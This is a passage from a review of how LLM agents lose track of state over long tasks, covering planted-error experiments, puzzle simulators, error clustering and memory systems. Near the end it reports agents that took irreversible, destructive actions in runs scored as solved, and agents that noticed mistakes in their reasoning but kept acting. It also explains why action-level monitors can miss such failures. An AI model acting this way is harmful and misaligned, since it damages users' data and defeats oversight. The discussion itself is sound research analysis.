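*Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) gives an example from command-line tasks with several segments. Among runs that reached a segment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed it 88% of the time on average and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Over six segments, these rates compound to final pass rates of 47% and 16%. The figures illustrate compounding but don't test whether errors are independent, because the averages are geometric means, which reproduce the final pass rate either way.

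Sinha's results test the formula and contradict it. For half the sequences to contain an error within 15 turns, a constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5%, but first-turn accuracy was almost perfect. Under a constant rate, turn accuracy would also have stayed level, but it fell as the sequences went on.

### Planting errors in the history

Accuracy might fall because the context gets longer, or because it fills with the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled what share were wrong, and measured turn accuracy at turn 100.

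With an entirely correct history, smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect. But as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, accuracy fell, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. The planted errors don't make the next addition any harder, because a correct update of a wrong total is counted as correct. Their explanation is that a language model learns to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a conversation full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another.

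*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) also finds that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. It models the error rate at depth $d$ as

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L},$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the starting rate, $\gamma$ sets how fast the rate rises and $L$ is the number of steps over which the model can still use its earlier text well. Take an invented starting rate of 0.1% that rises by 0.001 percentage points per step. The chance of an error within 100 steps is then 14% instead of 9.5%, which a small trial could easily miss. Within 1,000 steps it is 99.8% instead of 63%. In the paper's own measurements, which went up to 60 steps, the acceleration was modest.

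In the planted-error test, however, Qwen3 reasoning models, which reasoned in text before each answer, were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when all were right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two causes. Training rewards these models for succeeding at a task, which may weaken their tendency to continue a pattern. The software also removes old reasoning from the history, and the models' new reasoning didn't refer back to their earlier answers. Asking ordinary Gemma3 models to think step by step did not have the same effect.

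This shows that reasoning stopped old errors from causing new ones, but not that the models corrected the total. Turn accuracy counts a turn as correct if the model updates the total correctly, even if the total was already wrong.

Other remedies were less convincing. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the whole sum at every turn, Gemma3 improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped more. This works for a running total because the latest total includes everything before it, but it would make the folder agent lose its restriction on `contracts`.

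Self-conditioning appears beyond sums and 2025 models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) finds that wrong answers earlier in a conversation can lead models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make mistakes on spatial puzzles. Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% resembled self-conditioning, though an agent may keep repeating a mistake because it can't come up with another approach.

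### A wrong count that goes on counting

An error can also persist without causing others. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) had Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, process a ledger of 400 records and number each one as it went. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Adding one is much easier than looking up and adding a two-digit number, and the model could always continue from the previous count.

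Serval then changed one count in the model's history to ten more than the true value. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false number, and its count was still exactly ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. Each new count was correct given the last one. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every message, the model's count returned to the true value within two steps in all 20 runs.

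Irrelevant text before each record also caused counting errors in all 20 runs. The chance of a first error was only about 0.7% per step, but the model rarely recovered, and in one set of runs 5,072 of 8,000 counts were wrong. The error rate per step is therefore a poor guide to how often the count is wrong unless one also knows how long errors last.

### When the model repairs its errors

The independence formula leaves out repair, so it can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. Suppose that a correct total goes wrong with probability $e$ at each step and a wrong one returns to the true value with probability $r$. If $w$ is the share of runs in which the total is wrong, then $(1-w)e$ of the runs go wrong at each step and $wr$ recover. These balance when

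$$w = \frac{e}{e+r}.$$

With an error rate of 1% per step and a repair rate of 10%, the total is wrong about 9% of the time, however long the task. The formula without repair gives a 99.996% chance of at least one error within 1,000 steps. The first figure matters to a bookkeeper who needs only the closing balance, but an agent that deletes files along the way may do lasting damage while the total is wrong, even if the total is later repaired.

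Repairs don't always last. In another of Serval's experiments, the irrelevant text continued and the model received the true count only once, just after its first mistake. Of the 15 runs with a mistake, eight returned to the true count for at least five steps, but four of those later lost it again. In five others, the count was never right again. Sinha and colleagues could not see such repairs in their task accuracy, because it counts a sequence as failed from its first error. They also chose a wide range of values so that a second mistake would rarely cancel the first.

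### Scores, positions and state machines

In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models a complete list of changes to three people's scores, such as "Carol gives 2 points to Leo", and asked for one person's final score. When the models had room to write little more than the answer, they got 84.9% of single-step sums right but only 31.7% of questions with three to seven updates. With 50 or more updates, no model answered more than two questions in 20 correctly.

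When the prompt asked for written steps, accuracy on the shorter lists rose to 88.0%, and 12 of the 18 models answered every question correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 60 correct answers out of 60, but the initial score does not measure its arithmetic because all 60 answers had hit the length limit. Hou and colleagues tested written steps only up to seven updates, so their result for 50 updates applies only to models that have to answer immediately.

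Older models show the same gap between answering at once and writing out steps. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) described three people in a line who swap places, then asked models where one person stood relative to another. A random guess is right half the time. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 95% with no swaps to 54% after one. Llama 3 70B scored 54% after two swaps, while GPT-4o stayed at 96% or above through ten, even without written reasoning.

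With written reasoning, Llama 3 70B was right 86% of the time after one swap and 84% after ten. If it had made independent errors at the first-swap rate, its accuracy would have fallen close to chance by the tenth. The test used only 50 sequences, but the result suggests that the model's mistakes were concentrated in certain sequences rather than spread evenly over the swaps. In that case, multiplying the one-step accuracy across steps would badly underestimate how many swaps it could track.

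A state-machine task replaces arithmetic with a table of arbitrary rules, such as "from cat, on red, go to desk". In *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) gave models the whole table and then one action per turn. The per-turn accuracy of smaller Qwen models again fell as the task went on. Samiei and colleagues attribute this to self-conditioning, but they planted no errors, so longer context could also explain the decline.

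They also compared two machines with 80 rules each. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash was still fully accurate on the one with 40 states and two actions, but only about 50% accurate on the one with two states and 40 actions. Since the second machine has hardly any state to remember, they suggest that the difficulty is finding the right rule among 40 similar ones. When they gave two actions in one turn, accuracy collapsed unless the model could write out its reasoning, which let it record the state between the two actions.

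An error in tracking a state machine can disappear without being corrected. For example, if "red" leads to "desk" from both "cat" and "lamp", a model that has recorded "lamp" when the true state is "cat" will be right again after the next "red". An error in a running total stays until it is corrected or a second error cancels it, because adding the same number to two different totals never makes them equal.

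### New or already visited

In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) studied a record that grows during the task. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to solve puzzles in which rules convert some resources into others. The models wrote out a systematic search and had to label each inventory they reached as new or already visited. A program then replayed 24,000 responses to find the first error in each.

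Of 5,318 first errors, 92% came at a step where the model had to label an inventory as new or visited. These steps made up 57% of the opportunities for error, so their frequency explains part of that share. In 68% of all first errors, the model had applied the rule correctly and only reversed the label. The models made errors at fewer than 0.3% of labelling steps, but the searches were long enough that about 22% of the responses contained an error.

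Li and colleagues restarted 767 searches just before the model mislabeled an inventory as new or visited. Without help, 17% of the continuations were fully correct. Telling the model only the correct label raised this to 45%. But 87% of the unaided continuations still ended in a working plan, because most of the puzzles can be solved despite a flaw in the search record. Errors in a running total would not be so harmless.

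In a second experiment, on difficult science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers corrected one mistake in each of 329 failed attempts and let the model continue. Correcting the earliest mistake led to a right answer 18% of the time, compared with 11% for correcting a mistake picked at random. Much of the difference arose because restarting earlier left the model with less of the faulty reasoning to build on.

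### An early test on real code

*RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar failures in agents that edit software. Each of its 100 tasks required related changes in several files, so the agent had to keep track of what it had already changed. An agent based on GPT-4 solved between 12% and 27% of the tasks, depending on how detailed the instructions were. A human developer with five minutes per task solved 87%.

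Another test combined three tasks from the same codebase that the agent had already solved separately, and the agent solved none of the combinations. It seems to have lost track over the longer job, but compounding could explain some of the failures, since an agent that solves each task 70% of the time would complete all three only 34% of the time. Giving the agent an explicit account of the state improved its benchmark results by 43.9%, which is better evidence that tracking was part of the problem. These figures come from GPT-4-era agents and can't be used to judge current ones.

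### How long a total lasts today

Sinha and colleagues gave reasoning models lists of words all at once and measured the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. Large models that had to answer without reasoning failed beyond six words.

If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 additions. At that rate, the model's chance of a correct total would stay above 99% for only about 98 additions. The calculation is rough because a model can add a list in groups instead of one number at a time.

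Newer models still have this problem. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports failures by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 on long lists of additions. The paper also measures how many steps in a program have a value that would change the final answer if altered. This number is high for additions, which leaves little room for error. In a standard test of Python code, many samples were as sensitive as the additions, but many others were hardly sensitive at all.

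*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, in which a model carried an exact state through 196 dependent tool calls to compute an MD5 checksum. One wrong digit in that computation almost always spoils the result. Under the independence formula, at least a 50% chance of finishing correctly would require an error rate of at most about 0.35% per call. Serval notes that the round number, which was only implicit in that study, did drift, whereas the written count in the ledger test did not.

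These results come from different tasks, so they do not establish a single maximum length. An agent that can run code has little reason to keep the total itself, since a program can do so exactly. But *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) points out that a model may skip the calculator for a sum it judges too easy, or misuse the result the calculator returns.

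## Simulated puzzles with a known true state

Most agents have to track many facts at once, and those facts determine which actions are possible. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) asked whether an agent loses track of these facts gradually or suddenly. In their account, a task can grow with almost no effect on an agent's success until one or two more objects make the agent fail nearly every time. They compare this to water, which looks the same at 90 and 99 degrees and then boils.

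Testing for drift requires knowing the true state at every step, which is rarely possible in real work, so Song and Cai built three simulators that log the true state. In GraphNav, the agent moves through rooms whose doors need keys and switches. In ToolDAG, it calls a series of tools that need the results of earlier calls. In StatefulPuzzle, used for the main experiment, it moves objects between rooms and containers to complete a list of subgoals in order.

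### The planner, the updater and the grid

At every step, the agent calls the same language model three times. The Planner reads the record and proposes one action, listing the preconditions it treats as met. After the simulator responds, the Updater reads the new observation and rewrites the whole record, adding new facts and dropping outdated ones. The third call, Self-Diag, judges whether the action was valid but can't block it.

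Song and Cai score fidelity by comparing the facts in the record, $\hat{W}$, with those in the true state, $W^*$:

$$R = \frac{|\hat{W} \cap W^*|}{|\hat{W} \cup W^*|}.$$

Fidelity is the number of facts that appear in both the true state and the record, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. If the true state has ten facts and the record puts one object in the wrong room, nine facts match and each has one fact the other lacks, so fidelity is 9/11, or about 0.82. The score counts every fact equally, whether or not the next action depends on it.

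The experiment varied the puzzle's state size, which is the number of rooms, containers and items, and its dependency density, which is the number of preconditions for each subgoal. A puzzle of size 5 has two rooms, one container and two items, and a puzzle of size 20 has five rooms, six containers and nine items. Claude Haiku 4.5 attempted each of the 16 combinations 100 times, with a horizon of 40 steps. The table gives its success rates for one, two, four and six preconditions, followed by those of GPT-4o mini on the same grid.

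| State size | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 / 100 / 100 / 100% | 99 / 100 / 97 / 98% |
| 10 | 100 / 100 / 72 / 20% | 92 / 68 / 64 / 58% |
| 20 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0% | 46 / 9 / 0 / 0% |
| 40 | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0% | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0% |

Haiku solved every puzzle at size 5 and none at size 20 or above. The number of preconditions mattered only at size 10. Song and Cai then tried every size in between, with one precondition per subgoal. Haiku's success rate was 100% at size 12, 78% at size 13, 52% at size 14 and 1% at size 15.

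### The record fails before the actions do

Song and Cai also compared when the record failed with when the first invalid action occurred. They count the record as failed once its average fidelity over five steps drops below one half, and an action as invalid when its preconditions do not hold in the true state. In 71 to 78% of the collapsed runs they analysed, the record failed first, by a median of two steps. The invalid action never clearly came first. Fidelity fell over the last three steps, which looks more like a sudden loss than a slow decline.

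If this is right, many decisions that look bad are reasonable given the false record they were based on. More reasoning by the Planner would then help little, because the record it receives from the Updater is already wrong.

Before the main experiment, Song and Cai set two criteria for confirming their expected finding: success would drop by a large amount between neighbouring sizes, and the record and actions would fail at the same time. The results met only the first criterion. Song and Cai then based their explanation on the order in which the record and actions failed. That order is plausible, but testing it needs a new experiment designed for that purpose.

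The percentages also cover only runs that collapsed, so they don't measure how often fidelity dropped and the agent recovered. A supervisor would need to know that before treating low fidelity as an alarm. The two-step lead is also uncertain, because a five-step average lags. If fidelity fell from one to zero in a single step, the average would not drop below one half until the third bad step.

### One puzzle and four models

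Song and Cai chose StatefulPuzzle after a pilot with ten runs per setting. Before running any agent, they set a rule that success had to fall steadily as preconditions increased, follow a similar pattern for two models, and drop by at least 20 percentage points at some step. GraphNav failed because the two models' curves had different shapes, and ToolDAG failed because one model's success rate did not drop at all. Choosing a puzzle partly for its large drops makes it less surprising that the main experiment found one. But the pilot varied the preconditions, while the sharpest drop in the main experiment came from state size, so the selection doesn't fully explain the result. Still, because of how the puzzle was chosen, the cliff is a finding about one puzzle, and Song and Cai limit their claim accordingly.

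The agent's design may also contribute. The Updater writes out the whole record at every step, so each rewrite can lose a fact that the step didn't change, much like a compaction repeated 40 times. A program that edited only the affected entries would avoid this. Song and Cai tested no other kind of memory, and they note that the boundary depends on both the model and its harness.

Larger puzzles also have more subgoals, with three at size 10, four at size 20 and six at size 40, but the limit stays at 40 steps. To check whether agents were running out of steps, Song and Cai varied the limit at size 10 with six preconditions. Haiku solved 3 of 25 puzzles in 40 steps and 8 of 25 in 80, a difference that could be due to chance. These tests don't show whether 80 steps would have helped at size 20, where performance drops sharply.

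Chance also affects the other side experiments, such as those on distracting observations and the number of available actions. Four of these experiments include the same baseline setting, where Haiku's success rates were 8%, 12%, 20% and 40%. With so much variation between identical conditions, the experiments can't rule out moderate effects.

Song and Cai also claim that stronger models fail at larger sizes but keep the same cliff. They estimate that success falls to one half at size 14.0 for Haiku 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini. The two OpenAI results contradict the claim, since GPT-4o mini is smaller and weaker than GPT-4o. Haiku 4.5 is a year newer than both but falls to one half at the smallest size. The fourth model, Llama 3 70B, was below one half at every size they tried.

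Part of the problem is that the paper had no results for either OpenAI model at sizes between 10 and 20, so it estimated their boundaries by interpolation. If GPT-4o drops as sharply as Haiku does, its real boundary could be almost anywhere in that range. A single number also doesn't show how differently the models' results decline, or that each OpenAI model was better on one kind of difficulty. Judging from the paper's effect sizes, GPT-4o solved about 80% of the puzzles at size 10 with six preconditions, compared with GPT-4o mini's 58%, but only about 10% at size 20 with one precondition, where GPT-4o mini solved 46%. GPT-4o mini's results also fall from 92% to 68%, 46% and 9%, which looks more like a gradual decline than a sudden drop. None of the four models is close to the best ones of late 2026, so the particular sizes are weak evidence about current agents.

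### How small risks can produce a steep curve

Song and Cai call a transition abrupt if success drops by a large amount between two neighbouring sizes and the grid contains a region of high success and one of low success. But each size in their main grid is double the previous one, so many smooth curves would qualify as abrupt.

Suppose an agent has a small, independent chance $e$ of making a fatal state error at each of 40 steps, so its chance of success is $(1-e)^{40}$. In this invented example, $e$ is 0.1% with 10 objects and doubles with each additional object until failure is certain.

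| State size | Invented risk per step | Success in the example | Haiku's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 96% | 100% |
| 12 | 0.4% | 85% | 100% |
| 13 | 0.8% | 73% | 78% |
| 14 | 1.6% | 52% | 52% |
| 15 | 3.2% | 27% | 1% |
| 16 | 6.4% | 7% | 2% |
| 17 | 12.8% | 0.4% | 6% |

The risk grows at the same rate across all sizes, yet success falls from 85% to 7% between sizes 12 and 16. On the coarse grid, the agent would succeed almost always at size 5, 96% of the time at size 10 and never at size 20, which would count as an abrupt transition.

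Haiku's curve is steeper than this. Working backwards from its results with the same formula gives a risk per step of 0.6% at size 13, 1.6% at 14, 10% at 15, 9% at 16 and 7% at 17. Steadily growing risk doesn't explain a sixfold jump followed by a plateau, so something does seem to change between sizes 14 and 15. The puzzle gains a fourth subgoal somewhere between sizes 10 and 20. If that happens at 15, the jump may come from the longer task rather than from the model's capacity to track objects.

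Small errors can also go unnoticed until they add up. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, assume that a model's attention is slightly inaccurate, that the inaccuracies accumulate over the text, and that the model outputs a wrong token once they pass a threshold. Accuracy $a$ then depends on the length of the task $c$, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, their formula reduces to

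$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

For an invented noise rate of 0.005, accuracy is 99.97% at length 5, 86% at 10, 39% at 20 and 12% at 40. This curve starts with a plateau like Haiku's but then declines more slowly.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks, such as reversing a list. The formula fitted most of the results well but failed completely on one task. Assuming a constant rate of independent errors gave a poor fit. They offer the formula as an alternative to the view that models' reasoning collapses on long problems. Their tasks didn't involve agents, but in StatefulPuzzle too, a plateau followed by a fall is not enough to show that the model has started to work differently.

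### Two meanings of gradual

The dispute over whether failure is gradual or sudden mixes up how success changes as tasks get larger and how the record changes from step to step within a run. The record could decay slowly in every run and success could still drop sharply between sizes 14 and 15, if the decay became fatal just after the end of a size-14 task but just before the end of a size-15 task.

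*Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which Song and Cai cite as the main case for gradual drift, compares agents' tool calls with the standard path for each task. Successful and failed runs followed this path about equally closely up to the halfway point, and the gap between them became significant only after 75% of the run. Each departure from the path made another more likely. The paper concludes that failure is gradual and that monitoring during a run may help more than better instructions at the start.

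However, these figures are averages over many runs, so they could decline smoothly even if each run failed suddenly, as long as the failures came at different steps. The paper also measures which tools an agent chose, not whether its record was accurate. Song and Cai's step-by-step traces are more direct evidence about the record, and they favour sudden loss, but only in StatefulPuzzle.

### Errors that cluster and spread

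*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) shows that mistakes also cluster in more realistic work. In software engineering, a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% after a correct one. In computer use, the figures were 58.1% and 5.3%. Some clustering would appear even if mistakes never caused each other, because hard tasks contain more mistakes throughout. But the kinds of mistake also changed as runs went on. Faulty reasoning and planning made up 46% of first mistakes and 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions made up 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes. This resembles the order in StatefulPuzzle, although faulty reasoning is a broader category than a false record.

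In the follow-up, published in *World Model Science*, Song and Cai (2026) looked for clusters of errors in several settings, including StatefulPuzzle and simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. In the shop, a model with independent errors at the observed average rate produced fewer large bursts than the data showed. A model in which an error tends to persist into the next step matched the data much better. Some of this persistence may come from how they measured errors. The false note about the photographs is one mistake, but scoring every step would record it as a burst of 154.

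Access to evidence seems to shorten these bursts. In HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from two documents, errors were nearly independent when the model had the full context but became persistent when it received only the top two search results.

Song and Cai measured how far an error spreads by comparing pairs of StatefulPuzzle runs that differed slightly at the start. When each fact depended on only one level of earlier facts, the average difference was 0.12 on their scale. With two levels it was about 1.9, and it was no larger with up to eight. The difference stopped growing after roughly 7 to 12 steps, as it must eventually in a puzzle with a limited number of facts. Song and Cai therefore reject the idea that small errors grow without limit, as in strong chaos. Bounded errors can still be large, and the largest cluster grew from 7 errors to 490 when they lengthened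 the horizon.

False beliefs were much less persistent in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks such as finding an object and putting it somewhere else. Agents left wrong beliefs with a probability of 0.97, although Song and Cai had expected that they might get stuck in them. Agents also left beliefs associated with success with a probability of 0.82, so their main weakness was giving up good ideas too soon. One likely reason for the quick recovery from wrong beliefs is that an agent looking for a mug in the wrong cupboard sees at once that it isn't there. In the folder example, by contrast, no ordinary step shows the agent that its note about the photographs is false.

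### When every step looks acceptable

StatefulPuzzle also exposes errors quickly because it rejects any action whose preconditions are false, such as taking a lamp from an empty box. This may be why the first invalid action came only about two steps after the record failed. Many real systems would accept an action based on a false record. If an airline customer says at the start that she has to arrive by Friday and the agent later loses this fact, it can still book her on a Saturday flight, because the seat is available, the payment goes through and the agent has permission to book.

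*World Model Science* measures this mismatch by comparing two scores. Local validity measures whether an action is permitted and executable at its step, and fidelity measures whether the agent's overall picture of the task is correct. The gap is the difference between their averages, $L$ and $F$:

$$\Delta = L - F.$$

A gap of zero means that the agents' actions are acceptable (local validity) about as often as their picture of the problem is accurate (fidelity). On GAIA, a benchmark of research questions for general assistants, the gap was 0.857. Both scores range from zero to one, so local validity must have averaged at least 0.857 and fidelity at most 0.143. The agents kept taking acceptable steps while their picture of the problem was mostly wrong.

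The GAIA figure may overstate the problem. GAIA provides correct final answers but not the true state at each step, so an investigation that is on track but unfinished could score low. The airline tasks specify the correct state more fully, and the gap there was still 0.62 to 0.68.

Song and Cai also prove that local validity can't, in general, show whether the agent's tracked state is correct. They construct two tasks with identical observations, actions and tool responses at every step. The same action violates an earlier restriction in one task but no restriction in the other. In the airline example, a monitor that sees only the booking request would have to give the same verdict whether or not the customer had mentioned the Friday deadline. It could approve every action of an agent that is doing the wrong thing, however good its judgement. Access to the agent's notes wouldn't help if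 they also left out the deadline. The monitor would need the original conversation and the current bookings.

Checking only the final result can also miss harm. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found between 3 and 14 runs that counted as solved even though the agent had taken an irreversible, destructive action.

A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might catch some of these failures. Among runs with a first mistake, the agent flagged the error in its reasoning at some point in 61.5%. But in 72.6% it went on acting without correcting the mistake, so agents often noticed a problem and continued anyway. Predicting failure from early signs of strain was less promising. In the simulated shop, *World Model Science* combined such signs into a stress score, which ranked a run that later failed above one that didn't only 61.6% of the time, versus 50% for guessing.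 Task difficulty predicted failure almost as well.

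## Facts revised or misrecorded in an agent's memory

The airline agent made a mistake because it had lost the customer's Friday deadline. An agent can also make a mistake when it has every relevant fact but doesn't work out which ones are still true.

In this invented example, a research project employs 40 data annotators and needs one supervisor for every eight. In March the project manager tells an agent both facts and adds that she will therefore need five supervisors. In April she mentions that the team is down to 24 annotators. In May she asks how many supervisors to schedule. The answer is three, but the only number of supervisors stated in the conversation is five, and a search for "supervisors" will find it.

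An agent that updates a changed fact in its notes may leave other entries that are now false because they depended on the old value. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) describes this problem in existing memory systems. When a new fact conflicts with an old one, Mem0 overwrites or deletes the old entry, while Zep marks it as no longer valid. Neither system re-evaluates the entries that depended on it. If a project deadline moves, for example, the meetings and staff assignments planned around it stay unchanged.

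### Failures with all the evidence supplied

Fan and colleagues used LongMemEval, a set of questions about long chat histories, to find out how common state drift is under their strict definition. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 36 of 306 questions wrong. Poor retrieval could not have caused any of these errors, because the version they used gives the model every session it needs.

A judge model then checked whether the tested model had misunderstood the question, answered in the wrong form, invented an answer when the history contained none, or reasoned badly from the current fact. A failure counted as drift only if none of these applied and the answer matched a stale or incomplete version of a fact. Judges from two model families both classified 16 of the 36 failures as drift. It was the largest category, at 44%, but affected only about 5% of all questions.

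Drift accounted for 10 of 14 failures on questions whose answers depended on several sessions, but only two of eight on questions about a single updated fact. In one case, a user had mentioned a five-gallon fish tank, a new 20-gallon tank and, once in passing, a one-gallon tank set up for a friend's child. When asked how many tanks the user had, including the child's, the model answered two. It overlooked the child's tank even though the question mentioned it. None of the facts had gone out of date, so the strict definition of drift covers more than stale facts.

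Fan and colleagues also argue that drift isn't caused by a lack of reasoning. On 50 LongMemEval questions, letting the model reason before answering changed its accuracy from 84% to 76%, a difference that could easily be chance. With reasoning, the model corrected three of its eight original failures but got seven new questions wrong. Seven of its 12 failures were therefore on different questions, which doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that reasoning left the failures where they were. The test shows no benefit from reasoning, but it is too small to rule one out.

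On other benchmarks, the judge attributed 63.5% of failures to drift in shopping tasks, 38.5% in search tasks and 19% in travel planning, where misunderstanding the task was the main problem. These figures are probably too high. Two people labelled 12 failures, half of them chosen because the judges had disagreed. The judge called six of the 12 drift, while one person called one of them drift and the other called three. When a question asked for a date and the answer named a person, for example, the judge tended to call it drift, but both people called it the wrong kind of answer. The sample is too small and too difficult to give a corrected rate, but it shows that what counts as drift is uncertain.

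The judges also couldn't agree on why the agent had ended up with the wrong fact, so Fan and colleagues built a benchmark in which they knew the cause in advance.

### StateMemBench

StateMemBench has 234 simulated conversations about research projects, shopping and personal finance, with 322 questions in total. The shorter conversations have about 165 turns and the longer ones about 600. Each began as a list of operations, such as setting a rule or changing a value. A program replayed the list to compute the correct answer, and also computed the answer a careless reader would give, such as the most frequently mentioned value. A language model then turned the list into dialogue. Because the careless answer is known, the benchmark can distinguish drift from other mistakes.

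The questions cover four kinds of error. In a status error, the reader sticks to an earlier commitment after the situation has changed. For example, one user sets a rule that a quarterly bonus under $1,900 stays in the current account and one over $6,200 goes into a retirement account. A bonus of $7,017 arrives, and the user emphatically puts it towards retirement. The next bonus is $1,517, so it should stay in the current account.

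A salience error occurs when an agent recalls a frequently mentioned fact instead of the correct one. In one conversation, a research team decides to feature whichever model scores best, then keeps referring to a model with a score of 0.448 as its standard reference. Someone mentions only once that another model has reached 0.695. An agent making a salience error would pick the first model, even though the second scored higher.

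In a sequence error, the reader repeats a derived value after one of its inputs has changed. For example, a shopper who buys 10 snack packs a week calculates that two weeks require 20, then cuts the weekly amount to 7. The two-week order should now be 14, but the reader still gives 20. Compound errors combine several of these mechanisms.

The benchmark also includes control questions, which Fan and colleagues call anti-traps, where a later remark mentions a different value but the earlier answer is still right. In the staffing example, the manager might say that last year's project had 30 annotators. An agent that treated this as an update would replace a correct figure with a false one.

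The conversations are short by current standards, at roughly 3,000 to 15,000 tokens. Even so, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered only 14.9% of the questions correctly with the full conversation in its context. It may fail less often in ordinary use, because Fan and colleagues accepted only scenarios in which Claude Haiku 4.5 usually gave the careless answer. They also turned reasoning off and did not test the strongest models.

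### Links between facts

StateMem, the memory system that Fan and colleagues propose, stores facts in a dependency graph. After each message, a language model saves new information as short entries and links each entry to any others it depends on. In the staffing example, it would save "40 annotators", "one supervisor per eight annotators" and "five supervisors", and link the last entry to the first two.

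When the manager says the team is down to 24, the model marks "40 annotators" as superseded and adds the new number. An ordinary program then follows the links and flags "five supervisors" for rechecking. That entry stays in the record with the reason for the flag. When the manager asks her question, the answering model receives the current entries with an instruction to recalculate any flagged value it needs, so it divides 24 by eight.

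The program follows every link in memory, but it depends on the language model to record them. If the model saves "five supervisors" without linking it to the number of annotators, nothing flags the supervisor count when the number of annotators changes.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, StateMem answered 36.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 20.5% for the best alternative, which retrieved the ten passages most similar to the question. With the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B, StateMem scored 23.3%, compared with 14.9% for Mem0, the best of the other memory systems. But GraphRAG, which searches a network of entities and relations, scored 22.4% with Qwen, too close to StateMem's score to tell which is better.

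Most of StateMem's improvement comes from parts other than the dependency graph. DeepSeek scored 17.4% when the system saved entries without marking superseded ones, and 29.8% when it marked them. The full system scored 36.3%. Removing the instruction to recalculate lowered this to 30.1%, but removing the recheck flags instead raised it slightly, to 37.3%. The flags didn't help DeepSeek even with sequence errors, the type they were designed for. They helped Qwen, which answered 20.8% of those questions correctly with the flags and 13.9% without. Perhaps a stronger model that has the current inputs and an instruction to recalculate can identify stale values without a flag.

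A second experiment tested how much the structure itself contributes. The answering model received the conversation along with whatever an existing memory or search system had retrieved. Before answering, it wrote up to 250 words listing each change to the relevant facts in order, then applied rules for deciding which values still held. In the control condition, it received the same material and word limit but only summarised what was relevant. For Mem0 with DeepSeek, accuracy was 28.3% without the added conversation or the writing step, 56.7% in the control condition and 71.7% with the list and rules. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from adding the conversation and the summary.

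On StateMemBench, the structure added 15 to 32 points over the control across six systems and both models. On LongMemEval, it added 12 to 25 points for Qwen, but for DeepSeek the effect ranged from a five-point loss to a five-point gain. The larger and more consistent gain on StateMemBench may be partly due to how closely the rules match the errors built into that benchmark.

This simple method also did better than StateMem on the same 60 questions, with at least 56.7% correct for Qwen compared with 28.3%. An agent that can still read the whole conversation may be better off working out the current facts when it needs them. StateMem's store is meant for histories too long to reread, which the experiment didn't include.

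A capable model can also recalculate dependent facts when it saves a change. *MEME* (2026) found that most memory systems stored both the rule and the change but failed to retrieve or use the change. The largest improvement came from Claude Opus 4.7 with memory stored in files, because it wrote the new derived value into the files as soon as it learned of the change. This used about 23 times as many tokens as the baseline and didn't fully solve the problem.

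### Keeping dead facts and discarding live ones

An agent's memory can fail by keeping a fact that no longer holds or by discarding one that still holds. DeepSeek's results on StateMemBench show that an overall score can hide which of these errors occurred.

| Question type | Questions | Similarity search | StateMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 116 | 8.6% | 30.2% |
| Sequence | 72 | 18.1% | 34.7% |
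| Salience | 51 | 0% | 21.6% |
| Compound | 44 | 9.1% | 27.3% |
| Control, old answer still right | 39 | 100% | 87.2% |

Similarity search answered all 39 control questions correctly, out of 66 correct answers overall. Nothing needs updating in the control questions, so a system that hardly ever updates a fact would be expected to do well on them. On the other 283 questions, it was right only 27 times, compared with 83 for StateMem.

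StateMem's 87.2% on the control questions shows the opposite danger, that a model will abandon a fact that is still true. In the longer conversations, the recheck flags lowered its accuracy on these questions by 12.5 points by casting doubt on facts that were still true. The benchmark may underestimate this danger because Fan and colleagues accepted a control question only if Haiku 4.5 usually answered it correctly, which excluded the cases most likely to make a model abandon a true fact.

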